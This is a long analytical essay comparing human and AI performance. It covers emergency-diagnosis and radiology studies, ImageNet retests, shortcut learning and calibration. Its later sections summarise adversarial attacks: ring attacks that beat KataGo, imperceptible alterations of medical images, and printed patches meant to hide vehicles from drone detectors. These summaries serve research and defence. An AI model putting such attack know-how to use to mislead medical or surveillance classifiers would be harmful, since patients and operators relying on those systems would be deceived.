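In a study published in *Science* in April 2026, Brodeur and colleagues avoided the problem of hand-picked puzzles by using the records of 76 real emergency patients. At triage, when staff first assess a patient and have the least information, OpenAI's o1 model gave the correct diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% for one physician and 50.0% for another. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) gave a single figure of 55% for "physicians", which is the better physician's score.

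Real records contain the gaps and irrelevant details that editors remove from a published case, and nobody had selected these patients because their diagnoses were surprising. The physicians and the model worked from the same text. Other physicians graded the answers without knowing which came from the AI, so their opinions of AI could not easily affect the result.

The physicians and the model worked from the same text, which made the comparison even, but the physicians lost more of their usual information than the model did. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports the researchers' caution that clinicians also rely on images, sounds and nonverbal cues. A doctor can see that a patient is grey and struggling for breath, which the triage note may not mention. The two physicians were also internal medicine specialists, and emergency doctors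 might have done better or worse on a task closer to their daily work. The measure also differs a little from that work, because staff at triage mainly need to know who can't wait, and a clinician can get that right without naming the disease.

The percentages correspond to 51 correct cases for the AI and 42 and 38 for the physicians, so the AI led the better physician by nine cases. How convincing that lead is depends on how many cases only one of them got right. Suppose there were 15 such cases, 12 won by the AI and 3 by the physician. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in 28. If there were 25 such cases, split 17 to 8, the lead would still be nine, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine.

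We could infer little about physicians in general from even a very clear win over these two people, though the title of Rock-Torcivia's *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (2026) makes that broader claim. The model's score of 67.1% probably understates what AI could now do with the same records, because OpenAI has since replaced o1 with stronger models. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) recommends treating such models as a source of second opinions until researchers have tested them prospectively, on patients as they arrive. Trials of clinicians working with AI test that use more directly.

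### People at work and people in a study

Radiologists can perform differently in a study than at work, even on the same images. In *The "Laboratory" Effect*, Gur and colleagues (2008) asked nine experienced radiologists to read screening mammograms they had already read in the clinic, mixed with others that none of them had seen. Both groups contained a higher share of abnormal exams than ordinary screening does. The researchers compared each radiologist's original decisions about whether to call women back with their decisions in the study. On average, the radiologists did significantly better in the clinic and differed less from one another. An AI system that narrowly outperformed them in the study might therefore have performed worse than they did in the clinic.

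The reason can't be determined from the experiment alone. Radiologists in a study know that their mistakes won't harm any patient, so they may use a different threshold for calling someone back. The frequency of positive cases is another possible cause, and psychologists have studied its effect in some detail.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. People who rarely found anything gave up looking sooner. Later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues (2007) traced the effect to a change in threshold. Volunteers became less willing to say that a target was present, but no worse at telling targets from other objects. Short bursts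 of practice with frequent targets and feedback restored the threshold.

Radiologists, like volunteers searching artificial luggage, missed more targets when targets were rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare in the radiologists' daily reading. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, with cancer in half of them, they missed 12%.

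These results may be compatible with those of Gur and colleagues, who found better reading in the clinic. The figures of 30% and 12% count only missed cancers, whereas Gur and colleagues looked at sensitivity and specificity together. A radiologist who becomes more reluctant to call women back will miss more cancers but also raise fewer false alarms, and whether that is an improvement depends on how one weighs the two. The studies also used different hospitals and procedures, which may explain some of the disagreement.

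The result of the invented example, in which people had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 97%, can change if people's threshold moves with the base rate. Suppose that those figures come from a test set in which half the cases are positive, and that at a base rate of 1% the same people become more cautious, with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99%. Among 10,000 cases, they would find 70 positives instead of 85 and raise 99 false alarms instead of 297. The AI, at its original threshold, still finds 95 positives and raises 990 false alarms. It now finds 25 more positives than the people do and raises 891 more false alarms, or about 36 for each extra positive, compared with 69 in the earlier calculation. Someone who considers a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm should therefore choose the AI, although the benchmark figures favored the people. The AI's users could again move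 its threshold, this time until it also raises 99 false alarms, and see whether it still finds more than 70 positives.

### Ability and the conditions for showing it

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, describes these problems more generally by distinguishing competence from performance. Competence is the knowledge and capacities a person or machine has. Performance is what the person or machine does on a particular occasion, which also depends on limits such as poor eyesight, a short deadline or an awkward answer sheet. A low score may reflect a lack of competence or a limit that has little to do with the ability being tested. Cognitive scientists have long been careful to separate the two when studying infants and animals, but Firestone argues that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected the distinction.

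The ImageNet image classification challenge required a choice among 1,000 categories, including more than a hundred dog breeds, and allowed five guesses per picture. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2015) reported an error rate of 5.1% for one trained annotator and 12.0% for a second, who labelled fewer pictures. Some of their mistakes came from not realising that the right category was on the list. When He et al. announced in the same year that a network had surpassed human-level performance with an error rate of 4.94%, they were comparing it with the first annotator's score. That person might have recognised what was in a picture and still been marked wrong for not remembering a label. Later researchers measured human accuracy on altered image sets with more people and more practice.

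Firestone proposes several ways to make comparisons fairer. Researchers can give machines the limits that people have, for example by blurring images to match human vision. They can give people the limits that machines have, for example by making them choose from the machine's list of labels. Or they can give each side a version of the task suited to it, as long as both versions test the same ability.

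These remedies suit a scientist who wants to know whether people and machines see in similar ways. Someone deciding whether to hand a job over to a machine needs to know how well people do that job in practice. If radiologists at work are tired and interrupted, and miss cancers because cancers are rare, those misses affect patients even if the radiologists could do better under other conditions. A test for that decision should therefore keep the limits that people have at work and remove the ones that exist only in the test. The ban on reference works in Microsoft's first study and the absence of the patient in the emergency study were limits that existed only in the test. The rarity of cancer is a limit that radiologists have at work, but most test sets remove it.

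Firestone's distinction is still useful here because it points to a third option. If an employer can remove a limit that makes people perform badly, doing so may help as much as buying the AI. Reference works raised physicians' accuracy on the complex cases from 22% to 36%. A hospital that saw only the 22% figure might credit the AI with an improvement that physicians would partly achieve with better access to references.

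### How many people and which ones

A human baseline drawn from only a few people can be too imprecise to compare with AI scores. In *AgentClinic*, a benchmark in which language models play both doctor and patient, three physicians worked under the same instructions and constraints as the models, and their accuracy was 54%, give or take 28.5 points. That range, 25.5% to 82.5%, contains the scores of eight of the eleven models compared, including the top model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 62.1%, give or take 3.3 points. The physicians' average ranks third, but it is too uncertain to show whether typical physicians would do better or worse than any of those eight models.

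Adding more cases does less to cure this than one might expect. When every person judges every case, the variance of the average human score is roughly

P/k + C/n + E/(k × n)

where k is the number of people and n the number of cases. P is the variance between people, since some are better than others. C is the variance between cases, since some are harder, and E is whatever variation remains, such as one person happening to know one disease. More cases shrink the second and third terms but leave the first untouched.

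Suppose people average 70%, their individual abilities have a standard deviation of 10 points (so P is 100), C is 800 and E is 1,200. With 4 people and 200 cases, the variance is 25 + 4 + 1.5, and its square root, the standard error, is 5.5 points. Doubling the number of cases reduces the standard error only to 5.3 points, while doubling the number of people reduces it to 4.2. In a comparison with an AI on the same cases, the part of C that reflects cases difficult for both sides cancels out, so the number of people matters even more. With only two physicians, as in the emergency study, researchers can hardly estimate P.

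The experience and specialty of the human participants matter as much as their number. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* compares an AI system, MIRA, with two groups of physicians working under the same conditions as the AI. One group had four board-certified doctors at a university hospital in Germany, with 7 to 11 years in practice. The other had four residents, one of whom had only just passed the licensing exam, as well as a radiologist and a blood cancer specialist. Pooled results for all ten physicians would not represent either group well. Separate results let a hospital look at the group that resembles its own staff.

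Weak human baselines are also common outside medicine. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei and colleagues (2025) drew up a checklist from research on measurement and AI evaluation, covering a baseline's design, participant recruitment, testing, analysis and reporting. They applied it to 115 human baselines used in evaluations of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure differences between people and AI reliably.

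Under the STREAM reporting standard, developers should report the participants' number, qualifications and recruitment, along with their full scores and the conditions they worked in, such as time, resources and incentives. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and provide another way to interpret the AI's score. STREAM concerns tests of whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but the same details would have answered most of the questions about the doctors in Microsoft's comparison. Disclosure doesn't make a weak baseline stronger, however. Nori and colleagues described theirs openly, but the headline claim was still "four times".

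### Baselines that count against the AI

A benchmark can overstate human performance or understate the AI's, although critics of claims that AI beats humans usually look for reasons why the human score is too low. The mammography figures show how this could lead an organisation to reject a better system. Suppose a screening service runs a test in which half of the cases are cancers. The AI misses 20% of the cancers and the service's radiologists miss 12%, so the service keeps its radiologists. If they resemble the radiologists Evans and colleagues studied, they miss 30% in routine screening. The AI would still miss 20% if its threshold and the kinds of cancer stayed the same. If its false alarms were also tolerable, the service would have rejected a system that finds more cancers.

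Researchers can also handicap the AI by setting it up carelessly. In Microsoft's 2025 study, language models were an average of 11 percentage points more accurate when run within MAI-DxO than when given only a brief set of instructions. A comparison that used only the brief instructions would have understated the models' ability, much as the ban on references understated the doctors' ability. Slow publication has a similar effect, since the model tested, such as o1 in the emergency study, may be out of date by the time the results appear.

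The choice of reference standard can favor either the humans or the AI. If the right answer is defined as a panel's majority vote and the human baseline consists of members of that panel, their own votes help decide whether they are scored as right, and the AI is marked wrong whenever it correctly disagrees with all of them. Using biopsy results as the reference standard removes this advantage for the humans.

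These errors run in both directions, so a reader can't correct for them by discounting every claimed AI advantage by a fixed amount. To measure how well its own staff classify, an organisation can mix cases with known answers into ordinary work, as Evans and colleagues did, so that staff have their usual tools, interruptions and expectations. Placing 100 cases took nine months, and adding them faster would have made cancer noticeably more common, which would have changed the behaviour the researchers wanted to measure. The planted cases also need safeguards to prevent staff from calling in patients who don't exist.

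## Experiments that retest humans and AI on changed data

Testing people and AI systems on both old and new data shows whether the new cases are harder for everyone or only for the AI. An early example used ImageNet, the image classification challenge on which a neural network exceeded a human score in 2015.

### The rebuilt ImageNet test

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a second ImageNet test set by repeating the procedure used for the first. They took photographs from the same website, uploaded in a similar period, and paid online workers to pick out those that showed the right kind of object. Every model did worse on the 10,000 new images. The best model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72% with one guess per image, and from 96% to 90% with five. The loss equaled about five years of progress in the field.

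Chance couldn't explain the drop, because the margin of error with 10,000 images is about one percentage point. The drop also doesn't appear to come from developers tuning their models to the old test set over years of competition. If it did, the newest models would have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than older ones.

The remaining possible explanation was the images themselves. In the main version of the new test, an average of 73% of workers had picked each image as an example of its category. The researchers also built a version from the images that workers picked most often, where the average was 93%. Models scored about 2 points higher on that version than on the original test. Both new versions had correct labels and came from the same pool of photographs, yet average accuracy differed between them by 14 points. The main version may have been harder than the researchers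 intended, because they could match it only roughly to the original test using percentages that each came from as few as ten workers.

If the new images were harder for people as well as AI, AI's standing relative to people might not have changed. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* with five people who had trained for weeks on the 1,000 categories. The five labelled 1,000 images from each test set, shuffled together, and could consult example pictures and a guide they had written themselves. Nearly a fifth of ImageNet images have more than one correct label (a photograph of a desk may also show a laptop), so the researchers accepted any label that fitted.

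| | Original images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% |

On the original images, the best model scored higher than participants A and B, but on the new images it scored lower than all five participants. It led A by 3.6 points on the original images and trailed A by 1.5 on the new ones, because its error rose by 5.9 points while A's rose by 0.8.

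Differences of a point or two could be chance in samples of this size, but the model's drop is too large for that. A bigger weakness is that all five people co-wrote the paper, and three of them had earlier reviewed the test images to decide which labels to accept. Those three stayed away from the data for six months before training. The other two had never seen the images, and their scores were just as stable. The experiment is therefore good evidence that careful, well-trained people handled this change better than the models of 2020 did. We can't tell from it how hurried or less motivated people would have done.

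### Whether a benchmark ranking carries over

The models' ranking mostly stayed the same on the rebuilt test. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how general this pattern is by plotting models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on new data. They rescaled both axes with the probit function, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The points for 219 ImageNet models lay almost exactly on a straight line (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit). The researchers found similar lines for satellite images from later years and, with more scatter, for wildlife photographs from new cameras.

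Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Each image has a difficulty τ and each classifier a skill s, and the classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

accuracy = Φ[(s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)]

A harder test set with the same spread has a higher μ, which lowers every classifier's score by the same distance on the probit scale. The best model fell from 95.5% to 89.6%, a drop of 0.44 on that scale. The same drop would have taken person D from 95.7% to 90.0%, but D scored 94.8%. Images that were harder for the models were evidently not much harder for people, so the models' line can't be used to predict human scores. A hospital could use it to choose between two AI systems, but not to decide whether either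 will do better than its staff.

The linear trend between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data is sometimes too weak even to help choose between systems. Miller and colleagues trained networks to find tumours on tissue slides and tested them on slides from a new hospital, where staining and imaging were different. Networks that were 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals scored between 50% (no better than guessing) and 95% on the new slides.

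A strong overall correlation between accuracy on familiar and new data can also hide failures. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports on 1,800 models that were trained on chest X-rays from four datasets and tested on a fifth, where they had to decide whether an X-ray showed any abnormality. Accuracy on the familiar and new datasets had a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then searched the new dataset for images on which this relationship was reversed. They found a subset of 55,000, more than three-quarters of the total, on which the models that did better on familiar data tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.60.

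The reversal also appeared in models that the researchers had kept out of the search, while randomly chosen subsets kept the positive correlation. Both results make it less likely that searching so many images produced the subset by luck. The reversal did not appear in vision-language models, which take both images and text and had no special training for the task. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against treating this as proof that those models are robust, since they may have seen the public X-rays in training.

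### Learning the hospital instead of the disease

One likely cause of such reversals is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in its training data but not reliably elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model trained on photographs of cows in pastures that learns to call any animal on green grass a cow.

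In the best-known medical example, Zech and colleagues (2018) found that neural networks could recognise which hospital had taken a chest X-ray, and that this could help them predict pneumonia because the disease was much more common at some hospitals than at others. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a test has 5,000 X-rays from each of two hospitals, and pneumonia affects 30% of the patients at hospital A and 2% at hospital B. Each hospital places its own style of marker in the corner of the image. A model that looks only at the marker flags every image from A as pneumonia.

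| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A (all flagged) | 1,500 | 3,500 |
| Hospital B (none flagged) | 100 | 4,900 |

The model detects 1,500 of the 1,600 cases, a sensitivity of 94%, and has a specificity of 58%. Its AUC is 0.76, although it uses no information from the lungs. At hospital C, where every image has the same unfamiliar marker, it gives all patients the same score, so its AUC is 0.5. A real network would probably use both the marker and the lungs, so its AUC would fall less. Radiologists may know that pneumonia is common at A, but they can still read the lungs at C.

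Collecting more X-rays from A and B wouldn't expose the problem, because the marker would remain just as useful. Calculating the AUC within each hospital would, because the marker can't separate two patients at the same hospital. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, worked out when new data reveal that a model relies on shortcuts. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited still showed accuracy on the line, which suggests that the new data in those benchmarks don't stop the shortcuts from working. They recommend looking for events that do, such as a pandemic. Validation at outside hospitals, covered in a later section, can also do this.

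### Newer models and unfamiliar images

Newer models have closed much of the gap that the 2020 experiment found, at least on some kinds of distortion. Researchers used to test robustness by adding blur or noise to images, but models trained on images from the web have seen many examples of both. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore invented six distortions that are rare online, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with geometric shapes. They tested 58 models and 19 students on 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair.

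The best models matched or beat the best student on most of the distortions. They did far better on images with shapes, stickers or a checkerboard of light and dark squares. People and models performed similarly on the other three distortions. One of these breaks the image into bent vertical lines, and people beat every model on its strongest version.

Each comparison used the best model and the best person for that distortion. A company has to choose one system before it knows which distortions it will meet, so that system's lead over people could be smaller. The students also saw each image for only 2.5 seconds. When Ollikka, Abbas and Perin shortened viewing time in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), human accuracy fell to the level of the neural networks. With unlimited time, people did better than all the tested systems except Google's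 Gemini, which was also very good. An analyst who can study a photograph for a minute might therefore do better than the students.

How well AI reads text compared with people depends heavily on which images are tested. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026), six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, scored between 93.7 and 98.1 on reading text in images, compared with 98.0 for people. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) used distorted Chinese characters and overlapping English words that people could still read easily, but the vision-language models of the time failed badly. Newer models may do better on those images, but their scores on ordinary text don't show whether they do.

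People were also slightly ahead on *DistortBench* (2026), where the task is to identify how an image has been distorted. The majority vote of the human participants was correct 65.7% of the time, compared with 61.9% for the best model, but the human figure could plausibly be between 59.4% and 71.5%. The gap was much larger in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which tests scanning and counting more than classification. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%.

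Whether people or AI systems handle unfamiliar images better depends on the distortion, so these results don't support a general conclusion. "Unfamiliar" can also mean different things for people and AI systems. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) proposes grading changes in images by how much they reduce human accuracy. This gives researchers a common scale, but a change that is mild for people may still be severe for a model.

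Wrong labels can also distort the results, particularly when researchers build a difficult test from images that models get wrong, because some of those images are mislabelled. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that 36 models had an accuracy of 72% on the whole rebuilt ImageNet set but only 23% on images selected this way. On the selected images whose labels had passed a check, accuracy was 45%, so the drop was real but wrong labels had made it look much larger. People who named the objects correctly would also have lost points on the mislabelled images.

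### Altered exams and real clinical notes

Small changes to exam questions can lower a language model's score even when they don't change the correct answer. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) includes an experiment on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The model's accuracy was 65% on the original format, 60% with different symbols for the answer options and 55% with an added distractor. Few people would do worse because of new symbols, so that drop probably reflects a weakness specific to the model. A distractor could mislead people too, and measuring how much would require testing them on the same questions.

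Researchers have also altered medical questions with software that adapts to each answer. *Gaps in the Benchmark* (2026), from the German research centre MCML, describes a system that changes the question again after each correct answer, for example by adding an irrelevant detail about the patient's family. The models often failed. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the failure rate doesn't show how often models fail in ordinary use, because the software keeps looking for a change that makes the model fail. MCML reports no results for doctors tested the same way.

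Testing on clinical notes from real care is a bigger change from exam questions. BRIDGE, a benchmark from researchers at the American hospital group Mass General Brigham, has 87 tasks from 59 clinical datasets in nine languages (*BRIDGE*, 2025). According to Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026), the best of 95 models scored 44.8% on it, while top scores on medical exams reached about 92.

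The 47-point difference reflects a change in tasks as well as cases. BRIDGE includes extracting information from notes and assigning billing codes, which exams hardly test. Medical Economics also gives no score for clinicians. If doctors scored 80 on the exams and 40 on BRIDGE, the AI's lead would shrink from 12 points to about 5. If they scored 70 on BRIDGE instead, the AI would be 25 points behind. Both possibilities fit the published results, so the drop doesn't show that AI has lost its lead over doctors.

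*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the records of 3,437 emergency patients. The best model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, gave the exact diagnosis code 39.9% of the time. The task was hard because it required one precise code out of a very large number. On a set of 194 cases where the model had to rank a short list of possible diagnoses, its top choice was right 70.1% of the time.

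The researchers had two emergency physicians independently rate, on a five-point scale, how each new piece of evidence changed the likelihood of a diagnosis. The two gave the same rating 52.6% of the time. Rating evidence is a different task from choosing a diagnosis code, so this figure isn't a human baseline for the 39.9%, but it suggests that 100% is the wrong standard for judging the AI. In the emergency study by Brodeur and colleagues, the AI got about a third of the triage diagnoses wrong, which might have looked like a failure if two physicians hadn't done worse on the same test.

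### Confidence on changed data

An organisation that delegates only some cases to an AI system usually relies on the system's confidence to decide which ones. A system that was well calibrated on the benchmark may not be on new data, and measuring accuracy alone won't reveal the change. Suppose two models each choose between two answers and are right on 80% of new cases. One always gives its answer a probability of 80%, so it is well calibrated. The other always gives 99%, so it is badly overconfident. Perplexity, which rises when a model gives the right answers low probabilities, is 1.65 for the first model and 2.53 for the second.

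*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) compares saved versions of a model from different stages of training. On familiar data, the model's confidence and accuracy rose together. On shifted data, some confident versions kept their predictive power while their perplexity became much worse, and the most accurate version had one of the worst perplexities. A developer who chose a version by accuracy could get some of the least trustworthy probabilities.

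People can be overconfident too, so calibration also needs a human comparison. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) provides one for telling real faces from artificial ones. None of the 14 models tested in June 2026 beat adults in their twenties and thirties. About four weeks later, the researchers added five new models, and the best models were now more accurate than the young adults but still worse calibrated. Changing the practice images that these models saw first also altered about a quarter of their verdicts.

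Poor calibration matters most when no one checks the confident answers. Suppose a system settles cases on which it is at least 95% confident and passes the rest to people. On the benchmark, it settles 8,000 of 10,000 cases and gets 160 of them (2%) wrong. On changed data, it might be just as confident and still settle 8,000 cases, but get 800 (10%) wrong, and no one would see those errors. If its confidence had fallen along with its accuracy, it would have passed more cases to people, who could have caught some of the errors. A US Air Force test, covered under military target recognition, showed a more extreme case of confidence staying high while accuracy fell. Before delegating, an organisation can check for this problem by having people judge a sample of the new cases that the system would settle alone, then comparing both sets of answers with the reference standard.

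## Experiments with deliberate deception

A benchmark average is a poor guide to how a system will perform against an opponent who searches for the cases it gets wrong. Even if a bank's fraud-detection software scores 99% on a benchmark, a fraudster who finds one kind of payment it misses can use that kind repeatedly.

### Average error and worst-case error

Write h for the classifier, x for a case and y for its true answer. The error rate on a benchmark is

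average error = E[1{h(x) ≠ y}]

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false, and E is the average over the test cases. Now let A(x) be all the versions of x that an opponent could submit without changing the right answer, including x itself. Then

worst-case error = E[max over x′ in A(x) of 1{h(x′) ≠ y}]

When an opponent can try many versions of a case, the case counts as an error if the classifier gets any of them wrong. Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of versions, scattered at random. An opponent who tries 100 versions of a case finds an error with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, and one who tries 500 succeeds more than 99% of the time. In practice, classifiers tend to get similar versions all right or all wrong, which can make errors harder to find. But an opponent who learns from each attempt may need far fewer attempts.

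Whether people or the AI do better overall depends on how often someone interferes. If an opponent alters a share q of the cases,

overall error = (1 − q) × error on ordinary cases + q × error on altered cases

A hypothetical AI system has an error rate of 5% on ordinary cases and 90% on altered ones, while people have an error rate of 8% on both. The AI loses its advantage once about 3.5% of cases are altered. If a defence cuts its error rate on altered cases to 20%, it keeps its advantage until 20% of cases are altered. But the share of altered cases can't be treated as fixed, because more people will use an attack that works.

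Researchers often test a defence against the attack that prompted it. If a₀ is the best attack on the original system and h₁ is the defended system, testing with this fixed attack measures error(h₁, a₀). In an adaptive attack, the opponent redesigns the attack with the defence in place, and a perfect adaptive attack would reach the maximum of error(h₁, a) over all attacks a. That maximum is at least as high as the error under the fixed attack, and experiments on the board game Go have shown that it can be much higher.

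### Superhuman Go programs

A Go program has to judge whether a group of stones is safe and who is winning, although Go isn't a classification task, and Go programs are indisputably stronger than people. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The second program could check what KataGo would do in any position but couldn't read its internal parameters, and during games it could only place stones or pass, like any player.

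The first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. After the researchers added a rule against early passing, the attack lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained a new attacker against the defended version, and it exploited a different weakness by luring KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing the whole group.

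The ring attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo without the passing rule. KataGo used 4,096 "visits" per move (a measure of how far the program searches ahead), which Wang and colleagues estimate makes it much stronger than the best human players. With ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. It typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture.

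The attacking program beat KataGo, which beats professionals, but lost to human amateurs, so no single scale of strength fits all the results. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot without any computer help. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

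KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's practice games from ring positions. The original attack soon stopped working, winning none of 50 games against one version. After further training against the defended program, the attack won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences more thoroughly: practice on ring positions, nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, and a different neural network design. The table gives results for ring attacks trained against each system. The December 2023 figure for deeper search comes from *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary.

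| System | Defence | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Practice on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More such practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More such practice | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| Researchers' version of KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
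| New Go program | Vision transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because the attackers had different amounts of training. The rows do show that every defence failed against an attacker that adapted to it. The new rings differed from the old ones in ways that people find minor, and a novice can learn to avoid them all. Tseng and colleagues also found a second trick that doesn't involve rings. An attacker using it won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, which they consider enough for superhuman play.

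The defences did make attacks take more resources, and Wang and colleagues concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is that these programs learn mainly by playing against themselves, and most classifiers don't learn that way. Still, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports a similar gap in a card game. Programs that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 percentage points against an opponent trained to exploit them, although the researchers ran that test only once per program.

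In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, won a three-game series against KataGo. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls him the first human to defeat the program, but others had already beaten it with the ring attack. According to a Chinese newspaper report, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin started the second game with two extra stones, worth about 17 points, and won by 4.5. KataGo had 20 seconds per move, while he had five hours plus overtime. 권's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (2026) reports that he won the deciding game by 11.5 points. By contrast, a much weaker player who knew KataGo's blind spot could give it nine stones and still win.

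### Altered medical images

Software can make many small changes to an image so that a classifier gives a different answer but the picture looks the same to a person. A clinic that earns more for sicker patients would have a motive to use such software. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) cites one team that misled a system for detecting diabetic disease with changes people couldn't see, and another that found medical images more vulnerable than ordinary photographs.

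Recent work uses more realistic alterations. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) used an image generator to produce X-rays that substantially changed disease classifiers' predictions. By standard measures of similarity, these X-rays were closer to the originals than images from the other attacks in the comparison. Adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data, made the classifiers more robust, but none of the defences fully restored their performance on unaltered images.

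Adversarial training worked better in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026). The model had to find faint objects in CT scans of a phantom, an artificial stand-in for a patient, and the attackers had full access to the model. Training cut the success rate of one family of attacks to 7% for classification, and to 13% in a version that also covered locating the objects, without making the model worse at its task. Scans of a phantom vary much less than scans of patients, so a hospital shouldn't expect the same protection from this training.

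Such percentages are also incomplete. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that the success rate measures how many altered inputs the model gets wrong, but not how much the attacker had to change them or how visible the changes are. *When Background Matters* (2026) addresses visibility with three medical interns, who rated image quality and the clinical harm of the misleading text that AI models produced from altered images, but rating an image is different from diagnosing it. A generated change that looks natural might mislead a radiologist too, so to learn whether people would have done better than the AI, researchers would need to have doctors diagnose the altered images without knowing which ones they were.

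### Patterns that hide objects from above

An opponent who wants to hide a vehicle from a drone usually can't edit the drone's images. They have to change the vehicle or its surroundings, and the change must still work after printing, in sunlight and at a distance. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, first pasted patterns into aerial images digitally. On car roofs, a pattern designed to mislead the detector cut its average precision, a score that reflects both missed cars and false detections, from 56% to 6%. A random pattern of the same size cut it to 20%, so simply covering the roof caused much of the drop. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, also found that most of the apparent success against detectors came from simply having an object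 on the vehicle.

Printing changed which pattern worked best. In the digital test, strips around the car lowered the detector's confidence by 86% and the roof pattern lowered it by 73%. In video of a real street from about 40 metres up, the printed roof pattern lowered confidence by 66% to 80%, while the strips lowered it by only 57% or 25%. These figures don't give the number of cars missed, which depends on the detector's confidence threshold. Woo and Lee's table of physical results also cites an earlier publication, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), so the two papers may not be independent evidence.

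A test in the Mojave Desert had the opposite result. For *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues filmed a Jeep from a drone, mostly at 400 feet, with and without printed patterns in the scene. They tried the patterns on four versions of a common detector and called the physical attacks "entirely ineffective". Glare, dust and trees distorted the patterns but also made the Jeep harder for the detector to recognise.

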